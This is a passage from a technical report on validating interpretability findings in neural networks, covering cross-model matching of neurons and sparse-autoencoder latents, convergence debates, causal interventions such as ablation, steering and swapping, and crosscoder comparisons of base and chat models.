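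A low excess can mean either that nothing matches the candidate or that the mixtures match it as well as the neurons do. In the second case, the other model may well represent the concept without having a single neuron for it, so reporting the match scores for both the neurons and the mixtures helps.

Different models also split the same text into different tokens. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the token boundaries that both models share and averages each neuron's activity over the tokens between those boundaries. If one model splits "unhappily" into "un" and "happily" and the other splits it into "unhapp" and "ily", the whole word becomes one unit.

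### How many neurons recur

Gurnee's team compared five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in their seed, which should make shared neurons easier to find. Over 100 million tokens, just 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one model (1.27%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The recurring neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some responded to a single letter, and one responded to medical text.

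*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on five GPT-2 small models at three points in training. At the last point, 5.71% of neurons passed the 0.5 threshold, 11.33% passed at 0.4 and 2.41% at 0.6, so the share of universal neurons means little without a threshold. More than 80% of the neurons that passed at one point still passed at the next. The paper also reports that switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others barely changed them. It would be surprising if a model could lose about 94% of its neurons with so little harm, so that result needs replication.

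The largest replication, by Dravid and colleagues, uses a different rule, counting pairs of neurons that are each other's best match. Three of them had helped introduce this method in 2023. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) typically found about 50 shared visual concepts per dataset, such as contours and skin tone, across eight image models. The new study compares language models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with up to about 30 billion parameters. The number of matched neurons grows as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many neurons give about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls to about 40% of what it was.

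Untrained networks had few matches, and the number didn't grow consistently with network size, so the matching procedure alone doesn't explain the trend in trained networks. But two neurons can be each other's best match and still be weakly correlated, so a researcher testing a single candidate should also report the correlation.

Dravid and colleagues attribute the trend to competition for neurons. In their model, the usefulness of the concept ranked r falls as r^−β, and a network with N neurons represents the most useful concepts most cleanly. The number of concepts represented cleanly enough to match across models grows as N^(1/β), so an exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7. The less useful concepts stay mixed together, in ways that differ between networks. If this is right, two models could both represent a rare concept and still have no matching neurons for it.

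A neuron with a match in another model can be unusually specific to one concept. One matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B distinguished JavaScript from other languages in a collection of code with an F1 of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored only 0.09, because it responded to web programming more generally. This is a single case study, but neither the matching nor the neuron's training used a label for JavaScript.

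### Mapping spaces and sharing dictionaries

To look for a concept spread over many neurons, a researcher can collect activations x from the first model and y from the second on the same texts, then fit a matrix W so that Wx is close to y. Adding the candidate's decoder direction d to x changes Wx by Wd, so Wd is the direction to look for in the second model's dictionary. If x has 4,096 dimensions, a W fitted to fewer than 4,096 pairs of activations can usually reproduce each y exactly, even if the models have nothing in common. The researcher should therefore fit W on many more pairs than that and test it on new texts.

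Another option is to train a separate SAE on each model and correlate the latents. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) did this for several pairs of language models and compared how the paired latents' decoder directions were arranged. The arrangements were much more similar than with random pairings. However, they discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing and kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their top five tokens. The first filter alone raised the similarity scores considerably. These filters make sense for studying matching latents, but the resulting scores don't measure how often a latent has a match.

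Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, instead trained one dictionary of 6,144 latents on three image models: DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same list of latents. At each training step, one randomly chosen model's encoder produces the latent values z, and every decoder has to rebuild its own model's activation from them:

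âⱼ = Dⱼz for each model j

They measured how evenly each latent's activity was spread over the models. A latent scores 1 if it is active equally often in all three models, and 0.63 if it is active equally often in two and never in the third. The scores clustered around 1 and 0.6, with more than 1,000 latents near 1. A latent can be active equally often in all three models but on different images, so they also counted how often all three activated a latent together. Among each model's 1,000 most important latents, about 27% of activations in DinoV2, 34% in SigLIP and 33% in ViT were shared by all three models.

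Latents that were often active in all three models at once tended to contribute more to reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63. Part of this correlation arises because both measures rise with how often a latent is active.

Thasarathan and colleagues then looked for the shared latents in SAEs trained on each model separately. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.5, they found matches for 38% in ViT, 26% in DinoV2 and 23% in SigLIP, compared with none for random directions. The unmatched latents may be concepts that separate training missed, or they may exist because joint training favours latents that help reconstruct all three models' activations. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds would add a useful baseline, since those also learn some different latents.

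A newer method adds models without retraining the dictionary. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses adapters to translate each model's activations into a common space and trains one SAE there on four language models. With 32 latents active at a time, two models shared about 24 of them (an intersection over union of about 0.6). The overlap was just as high for OLMo, a model the SAE wasn't trained on. One latent responded to nationalities in every model shown. But the adapters are meant to make the models' activations comparable, so this agreement isn't independent evidence that each model has the concept. Fitting an adapter to an untrained model would show how much overlap the adapters can produce by themselves.

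### What a match rules out

The second model determines which explanations a match can exclude.

| Comparison | What a match suggests |
|---|---|
| Same design and data, different seed | The pattern doesn't depend on the model's random starting weights |
| Different training data | The pattern isn't peculiar to one training set |
| Same design, untrained | The pattern comes from the test inputs or the architecture |
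| Trained model, shuffled inputs | The matching procedure finds matches where none exist |

Most published matches between models are weaker evidence of a genuine concept than they look, because the models learned from overlapping data. Gurnee and colleagues used the same training data for every seed, and most of the models in *Rosetta Neurons* were trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection. Language models from different companies also learn from much of the same web text, so two models could share a pattern because they learned the same quirk of that text.

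Using the same decomposition method on both models can also produce the same artifact in both. Hedging, for example, depends on which concepts occur together in the text, so SAEs trained on two models can blend the same pair of concepts. The blended latents would be active on the same tokens and correlate strongly, even though neither model uses the blend.

For the blame-shifting apologies, a good comparison would be a model trained only on French and given translations of the same sentences. The researcher would have to correlate activity over whole sentences, because the words don't correspond one to one. A match couldn't come from the English words "sorry" and "you". If a French model with random weights also matched, some property of the translated sentences, such as their length or punctuation, would be enough to explain it.

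### Do models converge?

Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that as models improve, they converge on a shared representation of the world, whether they learn from images or text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If all capable models eventually learned the same representation, a concept found in only one of them would be suspicious.

The original paper's main evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours in vision and language models. Using 1,024 images with captions, it found each pair's ten nearest images in a vision model and ten nearest captions in a language model. The *mutual nearest-neighbour* score is the share of pairs that appear in both lists, averaged over all 1,024. If two of the ten images belong to the same pairs as two of the ten captions, the score for that item is 0.2. Better language models tended to score higher. *Representation Alignment Rests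 on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the original paper found only a very weak trend with another measure, CKA, which compares all the similarities between samples at once.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that model size can inflate such scores. With a fixed number of samples, CKA rises with the number of dimensions even for unrelated activations. Researchers also usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling which image goes with which caption and repeating the whole search. If c is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

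(observed score − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if the observed score is below c. An observed score of 0.5 with c at 0.4 becomes 0.17. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

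Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question the neighbour score. In a collection of 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. With millions of items, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make. When they increased the collection to 15 million items, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but it means the models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Scores for two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, stayed stable. They also found that the rise in the score with language ability levels off in recent models.

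In the newest reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that Gröger's comparison confused whether a measure is local or global with whether it requires distances to agree. Their global measure links all the items into a tree with the shortest total length and counts the links that two models share. That count also rose with model size, and it ranked the 204 pairs almost exactly as the neighbour score did. When they required the lengths of the shared links to agree more closely, the rise with size faded.

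This is good evidence that the agreement extends beyond immediate neighbours. But the main experiment used the same 1,024 items, so Koepke's objection remains unanswered. The debate gives reason to expect a candidate concept in most capable models if it is a broad category such as "car". There is much less reason to expect it in every model if it is a fine distinction that people haven't named.

### When only one model has the concept

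Failing to find a match is weak evidence against a candidate, because most neurons have no match even between models that differ only in their random seed. For example, if a test finds a match for 10% of real concepts and 1% of artifacts, failing to find one divides the odds that the candidate is real by only 1.1. Researchers can measure the match rate for real concepts by running the same test on known concepts that are about as rare as the candidate.

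A stronger model may also have learned a concept that weaker ones haven't, which is the most interesting case for a novelty claim. Size alone can make a difference. Dravid and colleagues found that matched neurons in larger Pythia models responded more often to code and mathematics, although all sizes were trained on the same mixture and amount of text. The researcher can therefore look for the candidate concept across a family of models. If it is missing from the small models but appears in several large ones, including some from another family, the small models plausibly lack the capacity to learn it.

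Training can also affect which concepts a model learns. Some latents in Thasarathan and colleagues' shared dictionary were active only for DinoV2, including latents for lines converging towards a vanishing point and for scenes tilted to one side. DinoV2 is trained to represent different crops of an image consistently, which may explain why it learned about perspective. People have known about perspective for centuries, so these concepts aren't new, but a search that accepted only shared concepts would have rejected them.

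Researchers can also search for such differences directly. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trains crosscoders, which are SAEs with a separate decoder direction for each model, on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. A latent with a substantial direction in only one model may be a concept that the other lacks, or one that both models have but the crosscoder failed to match. The same problem arises when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. Searching the second model separately for the concept can help to tell which explanation is right. For the strongest model available, the most informative comparison would be with a copy trained from a different seed, but training one would usually cost too much.

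## Changing the candidate inside the model

Several models can share a concept without any of them using it. To test whether a model uses a candidate concept, the researcher has to change the candidate while the model is running and see what happens to the output. How closely a latent tracks a behaviour is a poor guide to what changing the latent will do. Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 34.9%. They ranked latents by their statistical association with the task. Removing the top latent barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 40.3%, even though removing the top latent altered the activation four times as much. They picked the example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

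### Removing, adding and swapping

*Ablation* removes a latent's contribution. The researcher runs the model up to the SAE's layer, reads off the latent's activity z, and subtracts that much of its decoder direction d from the activation x:

x′ = x − zd

The rest of the model then runs as usual on x′. A variant called mean ablation sets the latent to its average activity instead of zero.

Some researchers replace the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction before removing the latent. The result should then be compared with the full reconstruction, not the original activation, as Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 60% with the original activation, 52% with the full reconstruction, and 50% with the reconstruction minus the latent. Removing the latent accounts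 for 2 percentage points of the drop, and the reconstruction accounts for the other 8.

If ablating a latent changes the output, the output depended on that latent's contribution in the texts tested. If the output doesn't change, the model may not use the latent, another latent may carry the same information, or a later part of the model may compensate for the loss.

*Steering* adds the direction at a strength α that the researcher chooses:

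x′ = x + αd

Adding the latent's direction to the model's activations works even on texts where the latent is inactive. An effect shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that they normally use it. A direction can have an effect just because it overlaps with directions the model does use, as in the earlier example of apologies and polite refusals.

*Swapping* takes the latent's activity from one input, A, and puts it into another, B:

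x′ = x_B + (z_A − z_B)d

Suppose the blame-shifting latent is active at 3 on "I'm sorry you feel that way" and at 0 on "I'm sorry I hurt you". Swapping the value from the first sentence into the second adds 3d. If the latent carries the difference between the two apologies, the model should now predict the replies that usually follow the first. This is usually the best evidence of the three, because the model produced that strength itself and the pair of sentences implies a specific change in the output.

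### Fixing the prediction in advance

The researcher should write down which outputs will change and by how much, and which won't. Suppose annoyed replies have a total probability of 30% after the first apology and 10% after the second, and that swapping the layer's *entire* activation raises the 10% to 28%. The researcher might reasonably predict that swapping the latent alone will raise the 10% by at least 6 points, a third of the full effect, and that the reverse swap will lower the 30%. The researcher should also predict that the probabilities of the reply's language and topic will change by less than 1 point. Otherwise, an intervention that just damaged the model could count as a success.

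*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures this as ablation specificity, the effect on the target divided by the effect on everything else. A ratio near 1 suggests general damage. The paper also notes that a latent can point in exactly the right direction and still fail, because its encoder may not activate when the concept is present.

Guo and colleagues offer a cheap way to estimate an effect before running the intervention. If g is the gradient, meaning how much the output changes for a small change in each number of the activation, the effect of ablation is approximately

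−z(d · g)

One backward pass per prompt gives g, which can be used for every latent at that layer. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear regression on the latent's activity. The regression used only the latent's activity on the last token, so it predicted no change when the latent was active only on earlier tokens. The gradient is useful for choosing which candidates to test, but a correct estimate doesn't support a latent's description, because the estimate doesn't depend on the description.

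### Controls

The simplest control adds or subtracts a random direction of the same length, which shows how much the model reacts to any disturbance. A candidate can easily have a larger effect than this control, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever the later layers respond to. A stricter control uses other latents that are active as often and as strongly as the candidate.

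Hoang and colleagues tested such latents on a task where Gemma 2 2B has to learn from examples in the prompt which word goes with which pair of trigger words. Removing nine latents that were consistently active on the task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. When they instead removed nine other latents that were active about as often and as strongly, accuracy averaged 93.6% over 20 repeats with different sets. Controls also matter when scoring whole dictionaries, because partly random dictionaries sometimes matched trained ones on causal editing.

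The inputs also need controls. The two apologies above both contain "sorry" and "you", so neither word can explain a difference between them. But they differ in length and in whether the speaker admits to an action, so the researcher needs many pairs that vary in different ways. The researcher should also test the latent at several strengths, mostly within the range it reaches on ordinary text.

### A worked example from neutrino physics

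*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* applies these ideas to PolarBERT, a model for data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. The detector records pulses of light, and PolarBERT condenses each event into 256 numbers. A small network called the direction head uses only those numbers to estimate where the neutrino came from, so no information about the event can bypass a change to them. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the 256 numbers and used separate sets of simulated events to find candidates, confirm them and intervene on them.

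They first tested *association*, mainly by comparing clean events with events dominated by "auxiliary" pulses, which the detector doesn't fully digitise and which are more likely to be noise. For each latent they calculated the AUROC, the probability that a random event of the target type activates the latent more than a random event of the other type. Chance is 0.5, and a main candidate needed at least 0.75.

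The next test was *selectivity*. Clean events also tend to be brighter, so a latent could pass the first test by tracking brightness. The researchers therefore compared events with similar pulse counts, total charge, numbers of non-auxiliary pulses and true directions, and calculated the AUROC again. These are some of the results from the set used to find candidates:

| Latent | Target events | Concentration in top 1% | AUROC | Lowest AUROC after matching | Verdict |
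|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Clean | 15.4 times | 0.913 | 0.818 | Passed |
| 946 | Clean | 15.2 times | 0.601 | 0.510 | Rejected |
| 973 | Clean | 2.1 times | 0.561 | 0.561 | Rejected |
| 195 | Auxiliary | 7.1 times | 0.832 | 0.827 | Passed |
| 261 | Auxiliary | 19.0 times | 0.661 | 0.642 | Rejected |

The third column compares the share of target events among the 1% of events that activate the latent most with their share among all events. Judged on those top events alone, latent 946 looks about as convincing as 640, and 261 looks the most convincing. On new events, latent 640 had an AUROC of 0.911, or 0.787 after matching. It responds to events that are both bright and clean. The researchers also found 207 latents whose average activity rose or fell steadily with the neutrino's angle from the vertical, but none passed the matching test.

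The last test was *causal relevance*. Removing a latent had to increase the direction head's error on the target events by at least 0.05 degrees. The increase also had to be clearly larger on target events than on others, and at least two standard deviations above the average for 20 control latents that were active about as often. Latent 640 failed, because removing it added 0.034 degrees, compared with an average of 0.024 for the controls. For scale, replacing all 256 numbers with their averages moved the predicted direction by 56.4 degrees. Writing the latent's clean-event values into auxiliary events had no effect, and neither did removing 194 related latents together. Its counterparts in dictionaries from three other seeds also failed.

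So far, latent 640 looks like real structure that the model doesn't use. But the researchers then trained a second head on the same 256 numbers to predict how large the direction error would be. Removing latent 640 raised the logarithm of one plus the predicted error by 0.31, far above the threshold of 0.02. That would turn a predicted error of 10 degrees into about 14. In the other three dictionaries, the rise was between 0.19 and 0.61. This is unsurprising, because directions should be easier to estimate for bright, clean events. But a claim that the model uses a latent has to specify an output, since latent 640 was important to only one of the two heads.

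Latent 195 replicated less well. Removing it lowered the second head's prediction by 0.059, but its counterparts in two other dictionaries had effects of only 0.011 and 0.015, and the fourth dictionary had no counterpart.

The most instructive failure is latent 973. Its average activity rises with brightness, and removing it added 15.0 degrees of error on bright clean events and 10.9 on dim ones. A researcher who tested only for an effect might have reported a brightness concept that the direction head depends on. But the latent fails the selectivity test, because its activity on a single event hardly distinguishes bright from dim (AUROC 0.532). The researchers also found that both raising and lowering its activity increased the error, and they interpreted this V-shaped response as evidence that the latent keeps the representation usable rather than measuring brightness. The V shape is weak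 evidence for that, because changing any information that a head uses correctly should increase its error in both directions. The failed selectivity test is a better reason to reject the brightness label.

The researchers also measured how the direction head's estimate responds to small changes in the 256 numbers, and a single axis accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity on new events. Moving along this axis changed the predicted direction, but no validated latent had a cosine similarity above 0.15 with it. The axis seems like a candidate for an unnamed concept, but it accounts for none of the head's sensitivity on the typical event, so it mostly describes a minority of very sensitive events.

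### Weekdays on a circle

The best-known positive case began with unlabelled SAE latents. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped latents with similar decoder directions and plotted the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the plot for one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and the plot for another showed the months in the same way.

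To find out whether models use their circular representations of weekdays and months, researchers asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, so although it has the circular representations, this task gives no evidence that it uses them.

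If Monday is day 0, day a has the position

(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

so Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to these positions, using only the activation's five main principal components. They then moved the point from one day to another and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions, so that other traces of the original day couldn't interfere. If the model uses the circle, moving Monday to Thursday should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday.

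In early layers, intervening on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the layer's entire activation. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components, but that comparison favours the circle because the five-component swap left other traces of the original day. Tests with points inside and outside the circle suggested that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

The fitted map relied on labelled days. The plane from the SAE latents came from unlabelled data, although placing the days on it still took labels. In Mistral's layer 8, moving the day within the SAE's plane put the new answer ahead by an average of 2.01 logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The fitted plane gave 2.58. But when the layer 8 planes were used in layer 6, the SAE's plane gave 2.32 and the fitted one had almost no effect. This is good evidence that an unsupervised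 method can find a structure the model uses. That structure was a plane, though, so someone studying the latents one at a time might have missed it.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around the circle. To work out which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers swapped the part of the activation that carries the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they swapped from month questions into addition problems, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never gave a month.

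The addition happens in layer 18, while the circle for the answer doesn't appear reliably until layers 22 to 25. The addition depends mostly on 28 neurons in layer 18. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer only reduced it to 86%.

The two studies are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the day at the token where the model reads it, and Feucht and colleagues examined the token where it computes the answer. Llama may use the circle to identify a month but not to count forward from it. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral may work differently. Either way, moving a point on the circle and seeing the answer change can't show which calculation the model performs.

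### Switching on a dormant pathway

An intervention can also work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how with an example of two numbers in an activation. The first is 1 for input A and −1 for input B, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for both inputs, but a later layer would change the answer if it rose to 1. Swapping either number between the inputs has no effect, because the first is never read and the second is the same for both.

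Now swap along the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71). A's component along v is 0.71 and B's is −0.71, so the swap adds 1.41v, or (1, 1), to B:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the answer changes. The direction v seems to carry the difference between A and B, and changing it changes the output, but the model never uses this route on real inputs.

One example comes from GPT-2, in a task where the model has to work out whether Mary or John receives the drink. Researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it produces a chosen answer. In the MLP of layer 8, swapping along one such direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while swapping the MLP's entire activation increased that preference by 8%. Something is probably wrong when swapping part of an activation has a much larger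 effect than swapping all of it.

Their check removes the part of the direction that can't affect later layers. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Removing that part reduced the direction's effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. They also trained a direction in the residual stream at a point where earlier research indicated that the model carries the relevant information. This direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 140.7%, so on average the model preferred the wrong name. In the same check, its effect fell only to 127.5%.

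Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. In their view, these effects are facts about how networks distribute information, and the check can reject correct directions. They use a toy network from the original paper that turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so its output equals its input. The third number clearly carries the signal. Replacing its value for an input of 1 with its value for an input of 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. After removing the part of that direction that can't affect the output, Wu and colleagues get only 1.8, so the check would reject the direction.

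The output is 1.8 only if the remaining direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is left at its length of 0.45. If you rescale it to length 1, as is normal for a swap, the output is 5 again and the direction passes the check. But then the supposedly illusory direction, (0.71, 0.71, 0), passes too, because a network with a single output number has only one direction that matters. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues also say that the network's division into faithful and dormant directions is artificial, since rotating the three numbers exchanges the directions' roles.

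Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 evidence. The direction in the MLP flipped the answer in only 4.2% of swaps, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often contribute to the same behavior, so one that shifts the preference by half is still significant.

A researcher with a candidate latent can leave this dispute open if they report the separate effects of swapping the whole activation, the latent alone, and the latent without the part that later layers ignore. An SAE's directions are probably less prone to the problem than directions trained to change an answer, because SAE training doesn't use the model's output. The risk returns if someone searches thousands of latents for the one whose swap has the largest effect.

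### Activations the model would never produce

The dormant pathway is a special case of a broader problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that even swapping values between natural activations can create an unnatural one. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 centred on zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. The paper proves that enough swaps will eventually produce a point outside the original region for nearly any shape, except a box aligned with the axes.

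In tests on real networks, adding an average difference, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and swapping along trained directions all moved activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if it activates a hidden pathway or alters behaviour that the test doesn't measure. How much it matters depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to steer the model may not care which pathway produces the effect, but showing that the model *normally* uses a candidate requires activations that the model could normally produce.

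Adding a training penalty that keeps swapped activations close to natural ones reduced the shift in a model with 7 billion parameters without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. This works when the researcher is training the direction, but an SAE latent's direction is already fixed, so the researcher has to check afterwards. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, measures how far an activation a is from natural ones with average μ and covariance Σ:

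D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

By default it flags any activation with D above 2. That cutoff makes sense for one or two dimensions, but with 768 dimensions an ordinary activation has a D of about √768, or 28. A safer cutoff is the 99th percentile of D over a separate set of natural activations.

Stronger steering makes the problem worse. Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, and Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiply a latent's activity by up to 15. Feucht and colleagues had to amplify their number directions tenfold to steer the answers, so their swaps are better evidence than their steering. Guo and colleagues found that nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside the space spanned by the differences between their observed activations. But they had at most 11 prompts per group, so those differences could span at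 most ten dimensions.

### Latents that detect one thing and cause another

A latent's effect can also differ from what its description suggests, even at natural strengths. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering had effects that the activating texts didn't predict. They also cite work that distinguishes latents that mainly detect a pattern in the input from those with a clear effect on the output. In their own experiments, published in July 2026, they tested whether a latent has the same effect each time. They removed one latent at a time in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's logits.

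One study used three SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,536 latents. One group of latents came from a task about which country a city is in. Among the latents with enough data to judge, only 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 consistently changed the output in one direction. Between 14% and 36% had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. The rest were too varied to classify or fitted none of the study's patterns, whose thresholds are fairly strict.

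Another group of latents was active when the model copied a word or followed a rule given in the prompt. Almost none of these had a consistent effect, which makes sense because a latent that helps with copying would affect different words in different prompts. Removing it should make "apple" less likely when the prompt calls for "apple", and "car" less likely when the prompt calls for "car". The prediction for such a candidate should therefore be a rule, such as "the word to be copied becomes less likely", rather than a fixed list of words.

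Context can also determine whether an intervention has any effect. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found in four models that interventions mainly promote outputs that the context already supports. Raising the blame-shifting latent might make annoyed replies more likely in an argument and do nothing in a recipe, so a null result in the recipe wouldn't count against the latent. The paper also found that filtering out directions that predicted a concept but had little causal effect improved median steering by 29% and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%.

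If the effect contradicts the description even in suitable contexts, the method may be at fault, as it was when absorption gave the "short" latent an effect on spelling. The test that revealed that fault can also be used on an unnamed candidate. The researcher finds a familiar concept that would explain the unexpected effect, removes that concept's direction from the latent, and repeats the intervention. If only the unexpected effect disappears, the description was incomplete. If the predicted effect disappears too, the familiar concept probably caused both.

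## A worked case of concepts said to be new after chat training

In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported several thousand latents that seemed to exist in a chat model but not in the model it was trained from. They suggested that the model had learned these concepts during chat training. The next year, another team repeated the experiment on an open model and found that about two thirds of the apparently new concepts were already there before chat training, but the decomposition method had hidden them.

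### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A *base model* has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into a *chat model* by training it further on conversations so that it follows instructions. The chat model starts from the base model's weights, so the two keep roughly the same coordinates, and a researcher can look for a direction from one directly in the other. Chat training also uses far less computing power than the original training, so there should be fewer changes to find. In this section, unlike the rest of the report, "new" means only that the model lacked the concept before chat training, even if people have always had it.

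Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, made the comparison with a crosscoder. For each token, a crosscoder reads the activations of both models and produces a single list of latent values z. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from that list:

x̂_base = D_base z + b_base

x̂_chat = D_chat z + b_chat

Each latent therefore has one activity but two decoder directions. If only the chat model has a concept, the base direction of its latent should have a length of zero, because anything else would add error to the base reconstruction. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, express this as a relative norm:

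relative norm = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

The relative norm is 1 if the base direction has zero length, 0.5 if both directions are equally long, and 0 if the chat direction has zero length. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if its relative norm is at least 0.9, so its base direction can be up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three obvious groups by relative norm. One large group was shared by both models, and each model had a group of 4,000 to 5,000 latents of its own. The researchers interpreted the latents in the two smaller groups as concepts "learned, or forgotten, during finetuning". They called the work preliminary, said they had cherry-picked their examples, and admitted that most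 of the model-specific latents were hard to interpret.

### How a base direction can vanish

Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Their crosscoder had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active per token and 3,176 were chat-only.

A base direction of zero length is good evidence that the base model lacks the concept only if training has no other reason to shorten it. The original loss gives it one. For each token, the loss is

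‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σ zⱼ(‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖)

so the penalty charges for the length of each direction separately. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the chat activation and 0.4 to the base activation, along the same direction, and its latent has an activity of 1. If the latent's base direction has length b, its part of the loss is

(0.4 − b)² + λb

With λ at 1, the base direction adds 0.4 to the loss at its correct length of 0.4 but only 0.16 at a length of zero, and no length in between adds less. The chat direction shrinks too, but only to 0.5. The relative norm is therefore 1, although the concept's real strengths in the two models would give 0.8. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*, an extreme form of the shrinkage that affects ordinary SAEs with the same kind of penalty. The base model still has the concept, but it now shows up in the reconstruction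 error.

The penalty was designed to count the two lengths separately in order to bring out model-specific latents. If it instead treated both directions as one long vector, adding a base direction of length 0.4 to a chat direction of length 1 would raise the total length from 1 to √1.16, an increase of about 0.08 instead of 0.4. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from Anthropic, that this version doesn't produce model-exclusive latents. The three groups were therefore partly a product of the penalty.

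The other fault, *latent decoupling*, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. A shared latent with an activity of 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2λ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with an activity of 1, give the same reconstruction and the same total penalty, so the loss is equal for both arrangements.

The wrong arrangement has an advantage when the two models use the concept in different contexts. Suppose both models represent it on some texts, only the chat model on others, and only the base model on a third set. An accurate dictionary needs three latents, one for each set. Two latents can achieve the same loss if one is active wherever the chat model represents the concept and the other wherever the base model does. That frees a latent for something else, but the chat model's latent then looks chat-only even though the base model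 represents the concept on some of the same texts.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were strongly active mostly on different texts. These pairs can account for only a small part of the 3,176 chat-only latents, but several base latents together can also reconstruct a concept.

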